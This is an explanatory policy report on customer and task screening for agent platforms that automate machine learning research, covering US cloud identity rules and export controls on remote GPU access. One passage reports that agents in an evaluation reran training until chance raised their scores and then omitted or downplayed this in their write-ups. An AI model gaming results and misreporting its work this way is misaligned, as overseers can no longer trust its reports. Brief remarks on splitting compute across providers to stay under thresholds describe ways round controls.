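# Customer and task screening for platforms that automate machine learning research

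## What do these platforms do, and why screen their users?

An automated research platform uses AI agents to run machine learning experiments for its customers. The customer writes down a goal, such as a model that answers billing questions more accurately. The agents plan the work, write the code, train the model on rented graphics processors (GPUs), read the results and pick the next experiment. With a one-sentence request, people can now commission work that they could not have done alone, or could not have done quickly.

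Platform operators have to decide whom to serve and which experiments to run. Customer screening examines the customer, including their identity, ownership, location and sanctions status. Task screening examines the goal, code, data, model and amount of computing of the experiment they request. Task screening has no tradition comparable to that of customer screening, which banks have long practised as "know your customer" (KYC), the duty to identify customers, verify their identities and assess their risk.

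### From a goal to the next experiment

Hugging Face, a company that hosts a large public library of models and datasets, publishes the code of an agent called ml-intern. The instructions for *ML Intern* include the sample request "fine-tune llama on my dataset". Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen data to change its behaviour, and Llama is a family of models that Meta lets people download.

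The program adds the request to a record of the conversation and sends that record to a language model, along with a list of tools the model may call. The model can use these tools to search documentation and papers, look through code on GitHub, open datasets, write plans, run code in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and submit jobs to Hugging Face's computers. The model replies with tool calls, the program executes them, and the outputs are added to the record for the next round. For the Llama request, the model would probably spend the early rounds reading about the dataset and later ones working on a training script, then run a training job whose logs come back to it as text. The model compares the logs with the goal and proposes a change. The cycle ends when the model replies without calling a tool, or after 300 rounds.

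The program asks the user to confirm before it launches a job or does anything destructive. This protects the user from the agent, which might otherwise run up a bill or delete a file, but it doesn't protect anyone else from the user, who can approve any job they requested. If the user starts the program with a single prompt instead of a chat, the program approves everything automatically.

CoreWeave, which rents out GPU computing, sells a more polished version of the same loop. According to StorageNewsletter's *CoreWeave ARIA Launches as an AI Research and Iteration Agent*, its agent ARIA (AI Research and Iteration Agent) entered preview inside Weights & Biases, a service researchers use to track experiments. ARIA can start from a customer's history. It reads thousands of past runs, forms hypotheses about what drives performance, designs and launches experiments, compares the outcomes with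 baselines and drafts a report. When the results are inconclusive, it proposes a follow-up. According to the product page, Weights & Biases' *CoreWeave ARIA*, researchers stay "in control by approving launches". Riley (2026), in *CoreWeave debuts ARIA agent to automate AI research in Weights & Biases*, describes CoreWeave pitching ARIA as an agent that runs the research cycle on its own, around the clock.

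Both descriptions can be true, but approval may not mean much in practice. In a conference demonstration that Conffab transcribed, the presenter opened one long chat in which ARIA had helped to run over 200 experiments. ARIA had downloaded the code and set up the jobs and GPUs, and was changing the code and the hyperparameters, the settings that govern training. A person asked to approve that many experiments is unlikely to read every script. Other agents work even faster. In *stratum*, a proposal for infrastructure to serve them, Phani, Strauss and Schelter (2026) describe agents that issue thousands of pieces of Python code per second, from quick looks at the data to complete training pipelines.

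Research systems go further than these products by also choosing the topic. The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced in 2024, takes a project from idea to finished paper and then assesses its own work. Sakana's team submitted three of the system's papers to a conference, and one scored high enough for acceptance, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese-language reprint of a Nature Portfolio article.

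### Three layers, three views of the same job

A request to one of these agents usually passes through the platform that directs the agents, a model provider that supplies the language model they run on, and a computing provider that owns the GPUs. Users of ml-intern see this division during set-up, when they have to enter one key for Anthropic or OpenAI and another for Hugging Face.

The computing provider knows who pays, which hardware they rent and for how long. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a 2026 taxonomy of ways to oversee AI computing, cites a proposal by Egan and Heim under which providers would add up a customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without opening the customer's data or code. Classifiers can also use the same metadata to distinguish AI training from other workloads. But neither method reveals whether a customer is training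 a model on chemistry or on customer service, and a customer can keep the total at each provider small by splitting the work among several.

The model provider sees the goal, the plan, the code and whatever logs the agent sends back, so it is well placed to notice intent. It sees the training data only where the agent quotes it. How much it knows about the customer varies a great deal. An ml-intern user brings a personal key, so Anthropic or OpenAI can link the request to an account. When a platform calls the model with its own key, the platform may be the only customer the model provider knows.

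The platform has access to nearly everything in a project. ARIA, for example, can read a project's runs, metrics, saved models and training code, and can connect them to related work by other teams in the same organisation. No other layer can so easily compare the stated goal with the code and results, so task screening fits most naturally here. But the platform is sometimes only software that the customer runs. A customer who runs ml-intern on a laptop can delete any check in it, and Hugging Face can then see only what reaches its own servers.

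The layers also don't correspond one-to-one with companies. CoreWeave owns Weights & Biases, so it can operate at two layers. But Weights & Biases still works with several clouds, according to Moor Insights & Strategy's *CoreWeave ARIA Points Coding Agents Toward an Autonomous Research Loop*. An ARIA customer's experiments may therefore run on another company's machines. Unless the companies agree on who checks what, each may assume that another has done the checking.

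### How capable are the agents?

If the agents were useless there would be little to screen. Two evaluations from October 2026 give answers that look contradictory at first.

Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI, built InnovationEval to test whether an agent can invent a machine learning method unaided. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first round. The evaluators chose a recent paper that the models had not seen, on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each, with no internet access, and asked for a new technique that would beat a strong baseline. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gains on a generous reading, and 15% once the evaluators allowed for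 how much it slowed training. Those gains seem to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to.

Later models that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper also did not match its score, so part of the problem was implementing a known idea.

"TasteVal" measures something narrower. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, wanted to know how well a model chooses experiments and interprets them, apart from how well it codes. The model under test therefore only describes experiments, and a second, fixed agent implements them on a single H100 (an Nvidia data-centre GPU). Each attempt ends after 40 GPU-hours or 120 hours on the clock. Jaffe and Sherburn ran 20 models on eight tasks, among them curating training data and fine-tuning, and recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions. The best expert attempt on each task serves as the baseline. The headline measure is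 a compute multiplier,

$$m = \frac{C_{\text{expert}}(s)}{C_{\text{model}}(s)}$$

where *s* is the final score of whichever run ended lower and *C(s)* is the GPU time spent reaching it. (The run that ended lower counts as having used its whole budget.) If the expert finishes at some score after 40 GPU-hours and the model gets there in 20, the multiplier is 2.

Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, without adjusting for the computing used, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up.

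The two results are compatible because TasteVal gives the agent a clear score to improve, while InnovationEval requires a new idea. Their findings on new ideas also agree. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a component missing from the existing literature. The human experts, working with the same budget, produced none either. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring function in four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, but with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. Anthropic's Fable 5.1, one of the later models that Epoch AI tried on the SDPO task, had a multiplier of about 1.7 on TasteVal, with an interval that included parity with the experts, and it still fell short of SDPO on InnovationEval.

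A third test had a similar result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors graded the results 2 and 1 out of 6. One of them, David Africa, called the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand", R&D World reports. All of these figures may date quickly. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

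The agents' weakness at invention offers limited reassurance for screening, because most of the misuse one might worry about on such a platform requires competent execution of a known method, which is what the agents do best. Such misuse can also cost little. At the $2.50 per GPU-hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume, 40 GPU-hours cost $100, far too little to stand out on a bill.

InnovationEval also found that an agent's own account of its work can be unreliable. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left them out of its write-up. A platform that relies on the final summary to learn what a job did may be misled, so it needs the code and the logs.

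### The harms that screening is meant to prevent

Governments use sanctions and export controls to keep advanced computing away from certain countries and companies, and one fear is that research platforms will become a way around them. Evasion of these controls is well documented. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. This is not direct evidence about remote research services, since those were physical chips, but it shows how much some buyers will pay for computing they cannot get legally, and renting is easier than smuggling. An automated platform would also supply know-how, since the agent does work that a restricted buyer might otherwise have to hire engineers to do. That concern has no documented case behind it so far.

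A second worry is that customers will build or alter models for harmful use. People already publish versions of downloadable models with the refusals trained out. The concern that someone would use an automated research platform to make a model for, say, fraud or weapons work is again an inference, though a short one. The request would look like "fine-tune llama on my dataset", and whether it was harmful would depend on the dataset.

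Copying another firm's model usually means distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers have reported large campaigns of this kind against their own services. An agent could write the script that collects the answers and then run the training. Researchers also distil models legitimately all the time, so distillation alone is weak evidence of wrongdoing. A platform needs to know whose model supplies the answers and on what terms.

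Faster frontier development by actors with weak safeguards is the hardest of the four harms to assess. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports from an expert workshop that AI systems are increasingly integral to research at the leading companies. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an estimate by the evaluation group METR that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration. This speed-up was observed inside a company with its own models, staff and enormous computing resources. It is conjecture that a less careful developer could buy a similar speed-up from an outside platform. TasteVal's tasks fit on one GPU, far below the scale of frontier training, so results on them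 may not carry over.

This harm also differs from the others because the customer may not be breaking any law. For example, a well-funded company with proper documentation might ask for help with a more efficient training method, and any objection would be to what the company will do with the resulting model.

### Why a platform needs both kinds of check

In banking, KYC requires institutions to verify who their clients are, identify the beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control the client) and understand the purpose of the relationship. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025) attributes these requirements to Recommendation 10 of the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Proposals to extend KYC to computing also go beyond checking identity. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025)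 proposes requiring cloud companies to verify customers, keep records of their use, report suspicious activity and refuse unverified customers any computing above a set threshold.

Two customers might each ask a platform to fine-tune a small model on factory maintenance records. One is a local manufacturer and the other is a subsidiary of a sanctioned company. Their code is identical and harmless, so the platform can find out that it is not allowed to serve the second customer only by checking ownership, not by inspecting the code. In another case, a researcher at a well-known university, with a verified identity and a clean record, asks for a model with its refusals removed. Customer screening would approve the request, even if it came from a thief using the researcher's stolen password.

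Customer checks and task checks can also partly make up for each other's failures. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a 2026 study of customer checks on chip buyers, warns that automated screening is limited by the quality of its data, and that a sophisticated buyer can hide behind a complicated corporate structure. The buyer's experiments may still look wrong for the business on the registration form. Conversely, a task is often ambiguous until the platform knows who is requesting it. For example, TasteVal covers training models to withstand adversarial prompts. A researcher may well need a supply of such prompts for this work, but an attacker would want them too. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 both refused one of TasteVal's eight tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the refusal was sensible or a false positive (a legitimate experiment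 wrongly flagged). Verified information about the researchers might have helped to decide.

The two checks also need repeating at different intervals. A platform can verify a company when it opens an account and recheck it occasionally, but the work changes with every experiment because the agent writes each one after seeing the last. A customer may get approval for a harmless goal and then steer the agent toward a harmful one, or the agent may drift into work that nobody requested. By the two-hundredth experiment in a chat, the description the platform first approved may cover very little of the work being run.

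## What would the proposed US customer identification rule for cloud providers require?

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also administers export controls, proposed a know-your-customer rule for cloud providers, similar to the one for banks. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would apply to American providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS), meaning rented computing, storage or networking on which customers run software of their choice. Providers would have to identify their foreign customers under a written customer identification program (CIP) and tell the government when a foreign person trained a certain kind of large AI model. Neither requirement has taken effect.

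The Bureau was worried mainly about hacking. Attackers rent American servers and move to new ones before investigators can obtain records through the courts. According to The Record's *Know-your-customer executive order facing stiff opposition from cloud industry*, these servers attract Chinese and Russian hackers because they provide an American internet address and the National Security Agency is not allowed to monitor American networks.

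### Who would have to check

A US IaaS provider is any US person that offers an IaaS product, including a free trial. "US person" covers citizens, permanent residents, anyone located in the country, and companies organised under US law along with their foreign branches, but not their foreign subsidiaries. An American company that resells another firm's cloud counts as a provider, though a pure reseller may adopt its supplier's CIP by agreement. The Bureau considered exempting small firms but decided against it, arguing that attackers could do wide damage through even a small provider.

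A foreign reseller is a foreign person who opens an account to pass on all or part of the service to someone else. The American supplier would have to make sure that each of its foreign resellers runs a CIP of the same standard, and produce a copy of that CIP within ten days if the government asks. If the supplier knows that a reseller has failed to fix a problem, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

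### What the provider would collect and verify

The provider would first determine whether the customer and all of its beneficial owners are US persons. If they are, the rest of the rule would not apply to the account. A beneficial owner here is an individual who exercises "substantial control" over the customer or holds at least 25% of it.

From foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, the provider would collect at least:

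- the full name, or every name under which a business trades
- the address, the places from which the customer will use the service and, for a company, the jurisdiction of incorporation and the names of its beneficial owners
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or a cryptocurrency wallet
- an email address and a telephone number
- the IP addresses used to reach or administer the account, with the date and time of each access

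The Bureau left passport and national identity numbers off the list because public feedback convinced it that checking them would be unnecessary and too burdensome.

The provider would then have to verify the customer's identity, using documents, other methods of its choice or both, until it can form a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is. The Bureau also wanted the provider to decide in advance when to refuse an account, when to close one, and how a legitimate customer who fails the check can seek redress. The draft isn't entirely clear about timing. It calls for procedures to verify customers before an account opens, but it also lets a provider set terms for using the account while verification continues, such as restricted permissions or closer monitoring.

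The focus on individual owners may leave a gap. A Chinese company with widely held shares could set up a subsidiary in Delaware and hire a manager who lives in California. The subsidiary and the manager would both be US persons, and it's possible that no individual would hold 25%. The account would then fall outside the rule unless "substantial control" extends to executives at the parent. The Bureau asked the public what that phrase should mean. Its list of required information does not include the ultimate parent, although the Bureau's 2026 rule on remote access depends on where that company is headquartered.

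A CIP also contains no question about what the customer plans to do. It is customer screening only.

### Records, certification and the exemption

Providers would have to keep customer identification records for at least two years after an account closes or the customer last uses it. The records would have to show which documents or other methods the provider relied on, what the checks found and how the provider resolved any discrepancy. Providers would also have to limit access to employees who need the records.

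Every year the provider would certify to the government that it has reviewed its CIP and updated it for new services and threats. On the accompanying form, it would describe its tools for verifying identity and for detecting malicious activity and large training runs, give its number of customers, and list its foreign resellers. It would also report how many foreign accounts it has not verified and the date on which it will shut off each one. A new provider would have to file before opening its first foreign account. Violations could bring a civil penalty of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Wilful violations could bring a $1 million fine or, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

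A provider could be exempted from most of these requirements by running an approved Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program. The provider would list the warning signs relevant to its accounts, such as suspicious identity evidence, anomalous activity or a complaint from a victim. It would look for those signs, respond to them, and keep the list current under the supervision of its board or senior management. The Secretary of Commerce would decide on each application after consulting the heads of defence, justice, homeland security and intelligence. Sharing threat data through an industry consortium and cooperating with law enforcement would count in the applicant's favour. The Secretary could revoke the exemption at any time, and it would never cover the training report.

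In effect, the Bureau was willing to accept abuse monitoring in place of identification. That substitution makes sense for hacking, which tends to leave traces and produce victims who complain. It suits a research platform less well if the concern is sanctioned customers, because their jobs may look ordinary.

### The power to restrict customers or countries

The Secretary could also use two "special measures" to order all US providers to refuse or limit certain accounts. The first would cover foreign persons in a named country where a significant number of people obtain US IaaS for malicious cyber activity or offer services that others use for it. The second would cover a named foreign person with a pattern of such conduct. Before choosing a measure, the Secretary would have to weigh the competitive harm to US providers and the effect on legitimate business.

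A measure would last up to 365 days unless the Secretary extended it. The Bureau gave two different timelines for putting it into effect. In the explanatory preamble, the determination takes effect 30 days after publication, but the regulation itself gives providers 180 days before they have to act.

### The training report

The training report is the only part of the proposal that concerns the customer's work, so it is a limited form of task screening. A provider would have to report when it has "knowledge" of a transaction, by or for a foreign person, that results or could result in the training of a covered model. Knowledge includes awareness that such a transaction is highly probable, and the government may infer knowledge if a provider wilfully avoids the facts.

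The proposed rule would cover a model only if it could aid or automate malicious cyber activity, such as finding software vulnerabilities, social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information) or generating disinformation. The model must also meet the technical conditions of a "dual-use foundation model" or have other "technical parameters of concern". A dual-use foundation model is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters, and performs, or could easily be modified to perform, at a level that poses a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

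The Bureau did not specify the technical conditions a model would have to meet to be covered, but planned to publish them later in separate interpretive rules. It suggested only that they might include an amount of computing used in pretraining. Almost any current chat model can draft a phishing email, so the capability test would exclude very few models, and whether a model was covered would nearly always depend on the unpublished conditions.

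Executive Order 14110, the presidential order behind this part of the proposal, set an interim definition that covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations on a very large computing cluster. An H100 GPU performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the 40 GPU-hours allowed for a TasteVal attempt come to about 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations, some 700,000 times below that threshold. Fine-tuning complicates the comparison, because the Bureau defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power. If the final threshold had included the original model's pretraining, a $100 fine-tuning job on a very large model might have been reportable, but if it had included only the new run, hardly any job on a research platform would have been.

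Providers must file the initial report within 15 calendar days of the transaction, or of learning about it. A foreign reseller has the same 15 days to report to its American supplier, which must pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction. Providers also get 15 days to answer follow-up questions and 15 to correct an error. The report must include the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, the type of chip and the arrangements for protecting the trained model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). It must also include security incidents from the past four years that exposed weights or source code.

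### Two executive orders, one of them revoked

The proposed customer identification rule stems from Executive Order 13984, which President Donald Trump signed on 19 January 2021. The order relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president regulate certain transactions during a declared national emergency. The order directed the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on foreign customers and authorised the special measures. The department began that September by requesting ideas in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), and received 21 comments.

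President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 added the training report and the checks by foreign resellers. In the White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023), Biden described the order as a further response to the same emergency over malicious cyber activity, which dates from 2015.

Trump revoked Biden's Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 but left the 2021 order in place. The Commerce Department could therefore probably still finalise the customer identification requirements and the special measures. It would need another legal basis for requiring training reports, because the instruction to do so was in the revoked order. The 2021 order partly supports the foreign reseller duties, since it already called for verifying foreign "sub-lessees", but only Order 14110 spelled those duties out.

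The proposed rule appears to have been neither finalised nor withdrawn by the end of 2026. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed but not finalised in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy collected in March 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security has since turned to export controls with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force from 19 November. That rule does not impose the CIP. The proposal belongs to a separate set of regulations, as the law firm Nixon Peabody's *Overview of the new rules regulating infrastructure as a service* (2024) points out, and the 2026 rule doesn't amend them.

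### Is an automated research platform a cloud provider?

The proposed definition has two main conditions. The service must provide processing, storage, networks or other fundamental computing resources, and the consumer must be "able to deploy and run software that is not predefined". A rented GPU server meets both. An online payroll application fails the second, because its customers can run only the program the vendor wrote.

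The software on an automated research platform is certainly not predefined, since nobody has written it when the customer signs up. Whether the customer deploys it is less clear. Someone who types a goal and receives a trained model may never see the operating system, whereas the Bureau describes the typical IaaS consumer as having control over operating systems, storage and applications. On that view, the platform is selling a finished application that writes code as part of its operation.

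The definition probably covers most such platforms, because it depends on what the customer can run, regardless of who wrote the code. A company that hires a contractor to program its rented server is still an IaaS customer. Customers can also often paste a script into a request and tell the agent to run it, in which case the agent is little more than an unusual way to operate a server. To stay outside the definition, a platform would have to stop its agent from running whatever code customers give it.

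The answer also depends on who supplies the machines.

**A platform that owns its servers** clearly provides computing, so only the second condition is in doubt. CoreWeave, for instance, would already be an IaaS provider for the customers who rent its GPUs directly. If its ARIA agent runs code of the customer's choosing on those GPUs, CoreWeave would have to run the same checks on ARIA customers. A company that sells only the agent service would have more room to argue that the rule doesn't cover it.

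**A platform that resells cloud capacity** is the hardest case. Suppose an American start-up rents GPUs from a large cloud provider and runs its agent on them for customers abroad. If it is reselling IaaS "in whole or in part", it is a provider itself and would have to identify those customers. If it is using the cloud to make a different product, it is an ordinary customer, and the rule would not cover its account because it is American-owned. Nobody would then have to identify the people abroad. If the same start-up were in London, the cloud provider would have to either make sure that the start-up runs a CIP or, on the narrower reading, identify only the start-up and its owners.

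**A platform that supplies only the agent** falls outside the definition because it provides no computing. When a customer runs ml-intern on a laptop and sends the jobs to a personal cloud account, the cloud provider would have to identify that customer. The agent's supplier may know far more about the experiment, but it would have no duty to check or report anything. It could take on such a duty by adding a hosted sandbox where customers' code runs, even as a free trial.

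In one of the Bureau's worked examples for the training report, an American company agrees to train a model for a foreign company, then has reason to believe, because of adjustments during training, that the model will meet the technical conditions. The transaction becomes reportable at that point. In another, the American company trains the model on infrastructure in a third company's building, and the company doing the training must report it.

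Both examples resemble an automated research platform more than a server rental. The first is even close to the case of an agent that changes its plan halfway through a run. The examples suggest that the Bureau saw training on a customer's behalf as within its reach. But the duty applies only to IaaS providers, and the company in the examples is described only as "a U.S. person", so they don't settle whether such a company counts as an IaaS provider.

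### Objections to the scope

Commenters raised a version of this problem in 2021. Many wanted the term "provider" defined as broadly as possible. Others asked the department to exempt companies that sell only platform as a service (tools for building applications on the vendor's system) or software as a service (finished applications). The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that the proposal reflected all relevant comments, and adopted a definition it called "expansive". It did not say how to distinguish infrastructure, platform and software as a service.

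The Bureau responded more clearly to other objections. Commenters argued that including foreign subsidiaries would exceed the 2021 order, and the Bureau left them out. Some opposed any exemptions, but the Bureau kept a way to obtain them. Others feared that special measures would drive customers to foreign clouds. In response, the Bureau offered procedures influenced by the Treasury's sanctions process and promised to minimise the costs. It did not directly answer the complaint that capable attackers would get round identity checks.

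The 2024 proposal drew new criticism of its scope. In *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, Slack, Duffy and colleagues warned technology companies that the definition would cover content delivery networks, proxy services and domain name resolution. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024) told the department that the definition "Lacks a Coherent and Rational Scope" and that the standards for a compliant "risk-based" CIP were insufficient. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, supported the aim of keeping foreign attackers off American clouds in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), but argued that deficiencies in the proposals would make them ineffective. The government, which would normally answer comments in a final rule, has not published a reply to any of the three.

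The coalition has a point. Someone who uses a domain name resolver sends it a web address and gets back a number. They don't deploy any software, so the service doesn't seem to meet the Bureau's second condition. If the Bureau was willing to read the condition that loosely, it would probably have counted a research platform too.

### What the Bureau thought it would cost

The Bureau estimated that the rule would cost American companies between about $277,000 and $171.7 million a year in total. The range is wide mainly because the Bureau did not know how many companies the rule would affect. The low estimate is based on 25 providers. The high one adds all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, though the Bureau said most of them probably don't resell IaaS.

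| Yearly cost, with one-off costs spread over ten years at 7% | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Learning about the rule | $3,004 | $397,308 |
| Developing a CIP | $25,122 | $2,307,484 |
| Checking new customers | $77,880 | $71,532,780 |
| Updating the CIP | $97,440 | $72,789,288 |
| Annual certification | $34,580 | $6,644,429 |
| Educating foreign resellers | $13,082 | $2,883,744 |
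| Processing reports on resellers and training | $25,525 | $15,155,250 |
| Total | $276,633 | $171,710,283 |

In both columns, revising the written program costs more than checking customers. This odd result comes from assuming that each company opens only 100 to 1,000 accounts a year that need checking. That range seems far too low for the four large providers that the Bureau believes dominate the market. The estimate for checks also leaves out existing customers, although the Bureau meant the CIP to cover them, and the total excludes foreign resellers' costs. The Bureau lacked the data to put a monetary value on the benefits.

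A research platform can estimate its own costs from the Bureau's figure for each new account, which is about 20 minutes of a manager's time, or $39. At that rate, a platform with 50,000 new foreign users a year would spend almost $2 million on checks, and many of those users might only ever run one experiment that needs $100 of GPU time.

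## How do export controls apply to computing and models used remotely?

For most of the history of cloud computing, US export law treated shipping a chip differently from renting one out. A company needed a licence to send an advanced GPU to Beijing, but it generally didn't need one to let a customer in Beijing use the same GPU over the internet if the GPU was installed in Kuala Lumpur.

In January 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in an advisory opinion (a written answer on how its regulations apply) that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud was not subject to export controls. It reaffirmed that view in 2014. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the Bureau took a similar position on hosted software. It saw no export when people abroad used a program on a US server, as long as they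 could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. A model available only through an online service looks much the same, because customers send it questions and get answers but never receive the weights.

Chinese companies used this opening. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) relays a 12 November Reuters report that a major Chinese cloud provider was discussing whether to lock in capacity overseas and that smaller AI labs were considering similar steps in Southeast Asia. Reuters relied on three unnamed sources, so this is weak evidence of how much capacity these companies wanted. Four days after the Reuters report, the Bureau released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which took effect on 19 November.

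### What section 744.24 restricts

The rule controls the supply of chips rather than declaring network access to be an export, so the old opinions still partly apply. Under the new section 744.24, a supplier needs a licence to export advanced AI chips or servers, re-export them, or transfer them within a foreign country if it has "knowledge" that they are going to a data centre that will provide a significant volume of computing to certain companies. These are companies headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counts more than 20 countries in that group, including China, Iran and North Korea. Hong Kong is treated as part of China. The Bureau will consider licence applications case by case.

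The control applies to the chips themselves, so it matters whether they have ever left the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the control targets overseas data centres. A Chinese company that rents GPUs in Virginia appears to fall outside section 744.24, because nobody has exported those GPUs or transferred them abroad. The customer identification rule proposed in 2024 would have covered that company, but it never took effect.

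"Knowledge" has much the same meaning as in that proposal, so an operator can't protect itself by never asking who owns its customers.

Under the ultimate-parent test in section 744.24, the Delaware subsidiary of a widely held Chinese company counts as Chinese because only the location of the parent's headquarters matters. The 2024 proposal might have missed such a subsidiary. The ultimate-parent test does not cover an independent London company founded by a Chinese citizen.

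The Bureau expects due diligence to go beyond the test itself. Data centres and chip exporters must look for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in Macau or a D:5 country. A 15% Chinese stake in a French company would not change where the company is headquartered, but a supplier should know about the stake and consider whether it gives the Chinese investor control.

Perhaps the most important part of the rule for research platforms is that it covers "direct or indirect" access to computing provided "to or for" a restricted company. If an agent trains a model for a company in Shenzhen, the computing is being used for that company, whoever wrote the code. It therefore doesn't help to argue that someone who only types a goal is not a cloud customer, though that argument might have worked under the 2024 proposal.

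A data centre can also come under the rule after its chips are installed. For example, a platform in Frankfurt might buy GPUs for European customers and sign up a large Chinese customer a year later. That change of use can require a licence, which must be obtained by whoever makes the transfer, such as the owner or operator. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that this applies even to a holder who took no part in the original export, such as a platform that bought its machines second-hand. A customer's status might also change if a Chinese company buys it, even if its work stays the same.

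Data centres that were already serving restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", which could make it hard for them to buy their next generation of chips. That may threaten a GPU business more than a fine would.

### How much computing is 12,000,000 TPP?

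The Bureau defines a significant volume as more than 12,000,000 in aggregate total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Nvidia rates the standard data-centre version of the H100 at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, leaving out a shortcut that skips zeros. That gives 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. The 8-bit figure is almost identical, because halving the length of the numbers doubles the speed. The threshold in H100s is then

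$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760 \text{ chips}$$

A B200, from Nvidia's following generation, has a TPP of about 36,000, so some 330 of them reach the same line.

To see what this capacity can do, one can turn the threshold back into a speed. In 16-bit arithmetic it corresponds to

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{16} = 750{,}000 \text{ trillion} = 7.5 \times 10^{17} \text{ operations per second}$$

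Real training runs don't keep chips fully busy. At 40% utilisation the useful speed is 3 × 10¹⁷, and 90 days contain 7,776,000 seconds, so

$$3 \times 10^{17} \times 7.776 \times 10^{6} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ operations}$$

This is about a fortieth of the 10²⁶ operations in the interim definition under Biden's order. Even so, the threshold permits, without a licence, a cluster that could train a model comparable to DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, though such a model would be far behind the best of late 2026. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. At that rate, 760 chips would need about five months.

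It also doesn't affect ordinary research. One of TasteVal's single-GPU experiments uses about 0.13% of the permitted capacity. Running 760 H100s for 90 days would cost around $4.1 million at the $2.50 per GPU-hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume, and a platform would notice a customer of that size.

However, TPP measures only speed, so a customer can stay below the threshold and still do a lot of computation by keeping the chips for longer. Seven hundred H100s come to about 11 million TPP, just under the threshold. Over a year at the same utilisation, they would perform 8.7 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly four times as many as the 90-day run.

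Splitting a job among data centres is harder, at least within one company, because the Bureau adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Four hundred H100s in Frankfurt and 400 in Dublin would each stay well below the threshold, but together they reach 12.6 million TPP. However, a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of three unrelated providers, and none would have reason to add up the total. If it rented them through one research platform whose software moved jobs among the three, the Bureau might argue that the platform had linked them. That argument is far from certain to succeed, because the definition seems to have been written for a single operator's network.

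### An exemption that depends on purpose

The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. The Bureau's reason is that these functions "do not pose the same national security threat" as training advanced AI. Recommender systems use a great deal of computing, and without the exemption an American cloud provider might lose a large and fairly harmless business.

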